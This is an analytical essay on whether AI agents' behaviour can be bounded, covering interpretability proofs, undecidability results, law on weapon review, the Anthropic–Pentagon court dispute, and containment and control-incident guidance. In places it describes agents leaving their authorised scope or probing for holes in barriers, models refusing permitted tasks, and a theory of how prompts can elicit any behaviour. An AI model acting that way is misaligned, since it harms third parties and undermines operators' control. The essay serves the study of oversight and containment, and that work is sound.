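Amodei hopes that interpretability will help bound a model's errors. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea. They reasoned that someone who understands how a model works should be able to prove something about it without trying every input, and that better understanding should make the proof shorter.

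The researchers trained 151 tiny models to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all, and on average the models got 99.92% of them right. The researchers also worked out how the models find the largest number. A model gives each number a weight, which grows about 3.4-fold when the number increases by one, and then copies the number with the most weight.

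One proof uses the models' general structure to show that if a model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. Shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations based on the weighting mechanism, and assume the worst case for anything the approximations leave out.

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proven |
|---|---:|---:|
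| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the weighting mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the models made the proof about four million times shorter while lowering the accuracy it could guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further weakened the guarantee much more. An operator who relied on the shortest proof would have to allow for mistakes on 30% of inputs, although the models make mistakes on fewer than one in 1,000. When the researchers left out one mathematical trick, the proven accuracy fell further, to 34.9%. A bound may therefore be weak because the proof is crude, even when the model is accurate.

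For some of the short proofs, the bound was tighter when the approximation was closer to what the model really computed. This supports the link between understanding and bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no structure that the researchers could explain. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how such errors grow from one layer to the next:

$$\varepsilon_l = K\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + r$$

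Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer *l*, *K* is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify an existing error, and *r* is the new error that each layer's approximation adds. If *K* is 2 and *r* is 0.01, the possible error is 0.01 after one layer, about 10 after ten layers and about 10,500 after twenty. In the real model the errors may mostly cancel out, but whoever writes the proof has to assume that they don't unless someone can explain why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation.

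### Scaling up the proofs

In a follow-up, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two research groups had already explained such networks in different ways, but neither explanation gave a useful bound, which exposed gaps in both. Using a new explanation that built on both, Wu and Jaburi's team proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, three times as fast as trying every input. But these networks have a single hidden layer, and a computer could check all 14,400 possible inputs almost instantly.

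*Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof, which is meant to remove the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. On a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the errors were small enough for a useful bound within a single layer but too large for one on the whole model. The paper calls the procedure "not yet practically applicable to large models".

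In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tried to bound how much an explanation can differ from the model it explains. The explanation was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's computation into features. They replaced words in a sentence with synonyms and compared the model's computation with the autoencoder's. In one example, the synonyms changed the strongest features from growing a pathogen to workplace culture. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they could prove a limit on the difference at each layer, but the limits for later layers were arguably too high for the features to mean much. Attacks also found large differences in those layers, so the high limits weren't due to an imprecise verifier.

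Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind lowered its proven limit by about 90%. Even then, the researchers could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would persist when words were replaced with synonyms. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next token changed in 21% of cases when the researchers replaced a single word. All of these limits apply to individual layers, because current verifiers can't handle the whole model.

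Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might do better to calculate what typically happens instead of seeking worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center has done this for simple networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. For the same amount of computation, the error was sometimes more than 100 times smaller than with sampling, and the advantage was larger for rarer events. Such a method could help an operator worried about rare failures, but it gives an estimate rather than a bound, and the main tests used untrained networks with random weights.

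### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some researchers think the obstacle is more fundamental. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point to Rice's theorem (1953). By this theorem, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

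For example, no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever log in to the supplier's server. If one could, someone could take any program, run it in a sealed simulation, and add an instruction to log in to the server as soon as the simulated program finishes. The checker's answer for the combined program would then reveal whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

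The theorem is about a checker for all programs, with no limit on time or memory. It is still possible to prove things about one particular program, such as that a program that only prints "hello" never logs in to anything. Melo and colleagues therefore propose building AI systems that are certain to stop after a finite number of steps, instead of checking arbitrary ones afterwards. An agent with a cap on its tokens and a fixed set of possible tool responses has a finite number of possible runs, so a computer could in principle go through them all. A run that is certain to stop can still do harm, for example if the agent deletes the database before stopping.

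Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that an algorithm can in principle check a single finite system, but objects that the check may take impossibly long. He adds that no algorithm can certify a property for all finite systems at once, or determine in general whether a system that modifies itself will keep a property after its next modification. The last two limits don't stop the security firm, because it needs a proof for only one agent and can repeat the proof whenever it retrains the agent or lets it keep new memories. The first objection is harder to avoid, because even a finite system may have $10^{100}$ possible answers to check.

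### Can a prompt bring out any behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that training can't make a model safe against every prompt if it only makes bad behaviour rare. They describe the model as a mixture of two components:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

$P_-$ produces badly behaved text and $P_+$ well-behaved text. The share α of the bad component may be tiny, but it isn't zero. A prompt can change the balance, because a model adapts what it writes to the text so far. If each sentence of a prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by $e^{\beta}$, the two components become about equally likely after *n* sentences, where

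$$\alpha e^{\beta n} \approx 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\beta}$$

From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With values of 18 and 5, the bad component starts with a share of one in 66 million, yet fewer than four sentences are enough to make it as likely as the good one. If training made α another thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only one or two more sentences. For one chat model, the formula predicted three sentences, and the experiment gave a similar result. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may help the attacker in one respect, because β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version without that training.

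According to the paper's summary, prompts exist that can trigger any behaviour the model has some probability of showing, but the theorem holds only under stronger assumptions. The bad component must behave badly after every possible prompt and remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. A model can have a tiny probability of writing a harmful sentence without containing such a component. Nobody knows how to extract these components from a real model, so the researchers used separately trained models instead.

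The attacker also needs room for a long enough prompt. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could serve as a guardrail, and they show that a model's refusals make the attacker's task harder as a conversation continues. The security firm writes its own instructions and isn't trying to corrupt its agent, but the agent also reads files on other people's servers, and the firm doesn't control the files' length or content. If the theorem's assumptions hold, training alone can't provide an upper bound on the agent's behavior in this case, but cutting the connection to the supplier's server still can.

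### Guarantees and missing connections

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes requiring proof-like guarantees. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in their system's safety. Critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and the paper argues that AI systems with equally serious risks should meet standards at least as strict. It also suggests that research could plausibly produce such guarantees while keeping the systems competitive.

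Gumbau Mezquita argues almost the opposite, that a system can't be both fully general and certifiably safe. In his view, methods such as confining the system or filtering its actions always sacrifice something, such as its generality or the exactness of the guarantee. This is a small sacrifice for a penetration tester, because an agent that attacks one office network doesn't need to do everything, and a narrower agent leaves fewer cases to prove.

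The description of the world is a more serious problem for the firm. If the client's network diagram left out the production line's dependence on the old server, even a flawless proof based on that diagram would not account for it. The firm would have to ask the people who run the factory, and could not prove that they had remembered everything.

### The same command, harmless or harmful

Even a complete diagram doesn't define the forbidden outcome. The same scan or code can be authorised or criminal, as with the login to the supplier's server, so a verifier that checks only the model's output can't distinguish the two.

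*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, makes this argument about misuse in general. One of their examples is a phishing email, which may contain only a request to open a link before a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which is never part of the model's input. To rule out phishing emails completely, a developer would have to stop the model from writing any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners.

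Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and they say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents. A reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it or in the way people use it, so neither approach should be ruled out. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider work on the model useless. But their argument is hard to answer for anyone who wants a proof, because a proof about the model alone can only forbid what someone can recognise in its output.

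The firm can avoid part of the problem by forbidding something simpler than harm. For example, a short filter program can enforce the rule "The agent sends no message to an address outside this list." The filter is far easier to verify than the model because the filter only compares each address with the list. The firm's client specifies who owns which addresses, and the proof holds even if the model gets this badly wrong.

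The rule doesn't prevent harm at addresses on the list. Deleting a table is routine cleanup if the agent created it for the test, but disastrous if it holds the client's customer records. The firm could block all deletions, as a developer could block all emails, and have an employee clean up by hand afterwards.

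## What does the law require operators to foresee, and can limits on access stand in for prediction?

The security firm and its client can agree on how much evidence they need before the agent starts work. An armed force has less choice, because the law of armed conflict requires it to consider an attack's effects beforehand. The main treaty, from 1977, sets no numerical threshold for how certain a commander must be.

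### What armed forces have to foresee

Additional Protocol I is a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 36 requires a state that develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 51(4)(c) prohibits attacks by means whose effects the attacker can't limit as the treaty requires. Under Article 57, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

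Article 57 requires a forecast of harm, so a commander who had good reason to expect little harm may have complied even if the attack went badly wrong. Article 51(4)(c) instead requires something closer to an upper bound, because it concerns whether anyone can limit the effects at all.

Neither article has a rule for rare disasters. Suppose an agent stays inside a military network in 999 runs out of 1,000 and disables a region's hospitals in the other. A lawyer who reads "expected" civilian harm as probable harm would count none, but one who reads it as average harm would count a thousandth of the disaster. In the Galić case of 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. Under that standard, a unit that never rehearsed probably couldn't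 use ignorance as an excuse.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, applies these rules to cyber operations. It treats an operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects. Copying files is therefore not an attack, but most of the experts would count disabling a machine if its parts then have to be replaced. So whether the rules on attacks apply also depends on a forecast. If a unit sends an agent to copy files and the agent sometimes wrecks the server, the unit's lawyers need to know that before they can tell whether those rules apply. The manual also considers malware unlawful if it inevitably spreads harm through civilian networks, but not if it spreads widely and damages only certain military equipment.

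The manual is not legally binding, but Additional Protocol I binds the more than 170 states that have joined it, including Britain and Russia. The United States hasn't joined, but it accepts many of its targeting rules as customary law and reviews new weapons under its own policy.

US forces must also follow Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which the Department of Defense revised in 2023. It requires that weapons be designed to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and be tested under realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again. But the directive expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would cover an agent that selects targets for a drone but not one that breaks into a power company's network. The department's law of war manual still calls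 for a legal review of weapons that employ cyber capabilities.

### A ban on unpredictable weapons?

In 2021 the ICRC called on states to adopt a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, mainly because such weapons are likely to strike indiscriminately. It also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on the rest.

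Britain and the United States have argued in United Nations talks that existing law is enough if states apply it carefully. Michael Schmitt, who edited the *Tallinn Manual*, took a similar view of autonomous weapons in 2013. This position has some merit because Article 51(4)(c) already prohibits attacks whose effects nobody can limit. States would also be left to argue about how much prediction the ICRC's word "sufficiently" requires. UNIDIR found that predictability varies with the user and the environment, which suggests that the same weapon could meet the ICRC's standard in one place and fail it in another.

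The case for relying on review is weaker in practice. States review their own weapons, usually in secret, and only a minority are known to have a review procedure. Under the present rules, a state may find no problem only because it hasn't looked hard enough. A new ban would put the burden on the state to show that it can predict an agent's effects, though it wouldn't make the agent easier to test.

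### What could a reviewer certify?

A general-purpose language model is hardly a weapon by itself, so a reviewer would have to examine the whole system that a unit wants to use, including the model version, instructions, tools and network connections. The reviewer could then certify something like "this version left its limits in fewer than 0.1% of runs on networks of this kind, with 95% confidence". That would require 2,995 test runs in which the model stayed within its limits. If each run lasts eight hours and the developer updates the model every month, the reviewer would need 33 copies of the test network running around the clock to keep the certificate valid.

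Repeated reviews also make it more likely that an agent over the limit will pass. Suppose 12 monthly versions in a row are all slightly over the limit. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 46%. A force that uses whichever version passed could therefore be using an agent that exceeds the limit it was certified to meet.

One remedy is for a force to run the model on its own computers and keep the version that the reviewer examined, though it will then also keep that version's faults and fall behind opponents who update. Another is to review the system's parts separately. A review of a list of permitted addresses, a log that the agent can't change and a switch that stops the run remains valid when the model changes, at least in the sense that engineers can check these parts without predicting what the model will write. The reviewer could certify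 these parts once and put an expiry date on the approval of everything else.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over whether a model is reliable enough for war reached two American courts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War told Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to drop all its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Offensive cyber operations were not in dispute, because the policy for the Department already allowed them.

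Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He didn't rule out such weapons permanently, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department to make the systems more reliable. In an email that January, he had based the restrictions on how the models behave, including their edge cases and failure modes. But his public statement doesn't include the systems' failure rate or the rate he would accept.

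Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to remove people from targeting decisions, so it and Anthropic may have disagreed partly about what "autonomous" means. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto. When Anthropic refused to give in, he designated the company a supply chain risk.

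The Department also claimed that refusals could make models unreliable. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes the appeal judges on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. The majority wrote that the Department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block tasks the Department considered permitted, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

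The evidence for this fear looks weak in the district court's account. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. The refusals the government cited came from the commercial version, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using instead of the government version. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Department. A force could still receive a new version that refuses more often, but a review before installation could check for that.

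In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

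Both claims about reliability can be true, since a model may attack the wrong target in one run and refuse to attack the right one in another. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges suggested at a hearing in May that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were together reason enough for the designation. After the government's concession, unpredictability alone can't distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, so the case for the designation has to depend mostly on distrust. Neither ruling settles whether an autonomous weapon built on Claude would pass a legal review, because the courts were deciding whom the government may exclude as a supplier.

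### When a tester's agent leaves scope

Civilian operators can be liable under criminal law, under their contracts and to anyone they harm. The main US computer crime statute punishes intentional access without authorisation, and its British counterpart requires that the person knew the access was unauthorised. If the security firm's agent logs in to the supplier's server while everyone at the firm is asleep, it is hard to say who had that intention or knowledge. Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* says rogue agents do not fit easily under laws written for people.

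A civil claim doesn't usually depend on intent. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer interviewed by Live Science, doubts that a company can avoid responsibility by saying the AI acted on its own. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, although a defendant can still argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable. The supplier's lawyers could answer that AISI's incident report had already described agents going outside their scope.

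The firm's contract wouldn't protect it from the supplier, because a client can't authorise access to machines it doesn't own. Permission to use a tool also doesn't cover everything an agent might do with it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to inspect a project's code but not to contact the person who maintains it.

Randomness makes such cases harder to prove. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. Participants said that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. If the firm reran the job 100 times and the agent never accessed the supplier's server, that wouldn't show that it hadn't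 accessed it on the night in question. To show that, the firm needs network logs that the agent can't edit.

### A ceiling on expected harm

Instead of predicting what the agent will do, the firm can restrict what it can reach. Let $L_{\text{in}}$ be the largest loss the agent can cause while it stays within those limits, $L_{\text{out}}$ the largest further loss if it gets past them, and *p* the chance that it does so in one run. Then

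$$\text{expected harm} \le L_{\text{in}} + p \times L_{\text{out}}$$

Every run causes a loss of at most $L_{\text{in}}$, and a share *p* of runs can cause an additional loss of up to $L_{\text{out}}$. The firm doesn't need to know what the agent will do inside the limits, or how often.

Suppose the worst the agent can do on the client's office network is to put it out of action for a morning, which would cost €20,000. If it gets out, it can stop the factory for a week, at a cost of €5 million, or set off a chain of failures among the client's customers that costs €500 million. The ceiling on the average loss per run would be as follows:

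| Chance of leaving the limits | Ceiling if $L_{\text{out}}$ is €5 million | Ceiling if $L_{\text{out}}$ is €500 million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| 0.004% | €20,200 | €40,000 |
| 0.1% | €25,000 | €520,000 |
| 1.5% | €95,000 | €7.52 million |

The firm's 200 clean rehearsals support only the last row. To reach the 0.004% row by rehearsing, it would need about 75,000 clean runs. Even with limits on access, then, the firm still has to estimate a small probability, and the more damage the agent could do outside, the more precisely the firm has to know *p*. The ceiling also limits only the average loss, so a single bad run can still cause a loss of $L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{out}}$, however small *p* is.

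*p* is the chance that the agent tries to get out multiplied by the chance that the barrier fails when it does. If the agent tries in 10% of runs and the barrier fails in 1% of those, *p* is 0.1%. If the next model tries just as often but can find a gap in 10% of its attempts, *p* rises to 1%, and the ceiling in the €5 million case rises from €25,000 to €70,000 even though the network is unchanged. Cotra, of the Hugging Face investigation, makes this argument in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. She calls concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they still have the same motives.

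Her objection is stronger against some barriers than others. A better agent may be able to get past a password or a software filter on a connected machine. If there is no connection at all, the barrier fails mainly when somebody has set it up wrongly, as happened in the incidents of July 2026. Network engineers can look for such mistakes without knowing anything about the model, but they can miss one, so *p* still isn't zero.

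### Attackers need reach

Limits on access work best as a substitute for prediction when operators don't need to attack anything real. An evaluator can use simulated targets on a sealed network, which brings $L_{\text{in}}$ close to zero. The security firm could also keep the agent on its copy of the client's network, but the client has paid to learn whether the real network is secure. The agent therefore has to reach real machines, and every machine it can reach adds to the damage it can do.

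A military unit has even less control, because its opponent built the network. If a command post and a hospital share a server, harm to the hospital belongs in $L_{\text{in}}$ from the beginning. The unit can confine the agent to a few machines, but tighter limits make the attack less likely to succeed. Article 57 leaves room for this trade-off, since it requires only feasible precautions. But a unit that can't describe the network can't say what $L_{\text{in}}$ is. A criminal extorting money may prefer a large $L_{\text{in}}$, because it gives the victim more reason to pay.

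An attack can also do harm beyond the systems the attacker had access to. NotPetya, a destructive program that involved no AI, first struck users of Ukrainian tax software in June 2017 and then spread by itself from network to network. It shut down much of the shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and hit the drug maker Merck. The White House later put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military, but the program also reached Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. This suggests that the attackers didn't control where it went, even if they didn't mind damage abroad.

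NotPetya resembles the *Tallinn Manual*'s example of unlawful malware. Anyone who had its code could have worked out what it would do to a given computer, but to predict the damage they would also have had to know which foreign companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to their networks elsewhere. An attacker who had estimated $L_{\text{in}}$ from the value of the Ukrainian computers would have been wrong by billions of dollars. The estimate has to include everything that depends on the machines within reach, including dependencies their owners may not know about.

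### "Control incidents"

Government advice has moved towards containment. In May 2026, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand told organisations to assume that AI agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency, according to guidance quoted by the AI company TinyFish.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for people who train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies call these agents "super intelligence", or SI. An executive order has directed federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

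National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on its task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If the firm's agent logs in to the supplier's server uninstructed to finish the job, that may be a control incident, but not if it was following an instruction somebody planted in a file it read. The supplier suffers the same loss either way, so the firm would have to count both when it estimates *p*.

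The practices are largely ordinary security measures. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, use infrastructure that they discard afterwards, and route network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved addresses. They should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Senior leaders should approve the remaining risk before a run starts. After an incident, operators should stop the agent, pause similar ones, and restart only after verifying that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have a policy for what to shut down when monitoring fails.

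The document creates no legal duties, but an article in National Law Review predicts that it will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If courts agree, a firm that left an unnecessary connection open could struggle to defend itself, even if its forecast was good. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices are written for the organisations running the agents and leave out those the agents harm. Mitiga has a commercial interest because it sells security services, but the objection applies to the supplier, which would learn of the firm's test only after the damage.

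A stopping rule needs a time limit, and OpenAI has published one for its own training and tests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The agent may therefore keep running for up to an hour after the concern arises. A pause by then limits damage that builds up slowly, such as copying a large database, but deleting the database may take seconds. For irreversible actions, the firm would need to hold the command until somebody approves it.

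A unit needs some way to halt an agent, because Article 57 requires the unit to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. But stopping has drawbacks in war too, since an agent that stops at every false alarm would behave much like the overly constrained models that worried the appeals court.

### Safety cases

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk with evidence for each claim. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because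 new capability levels bring new complexity.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was training its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. These tests provide useful evidence about how often the barrier fails, but only against the models that took part. OpenAI no longer thinks isolation is enough by itself, and combines it with monitoring, alignment and other controls.

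The firm could use the inequality in a safety case for the factory job, claiming that the average loss will stay below €30,000 per run. If $L_{\text{in}}$ were €20,000 and $L_{\text{out}}$ were €5 million, it would have to show that *p* is at most 0.2%, which would take about 1,500 clean rehearsals or convincing evidence that no route out exists. But the old server that feeds the production line is in scope, so the loss from stopping the factory belongs in $L_{\text{in}}$, and the bound on average loss is at least €5 million even if *p* is zero.
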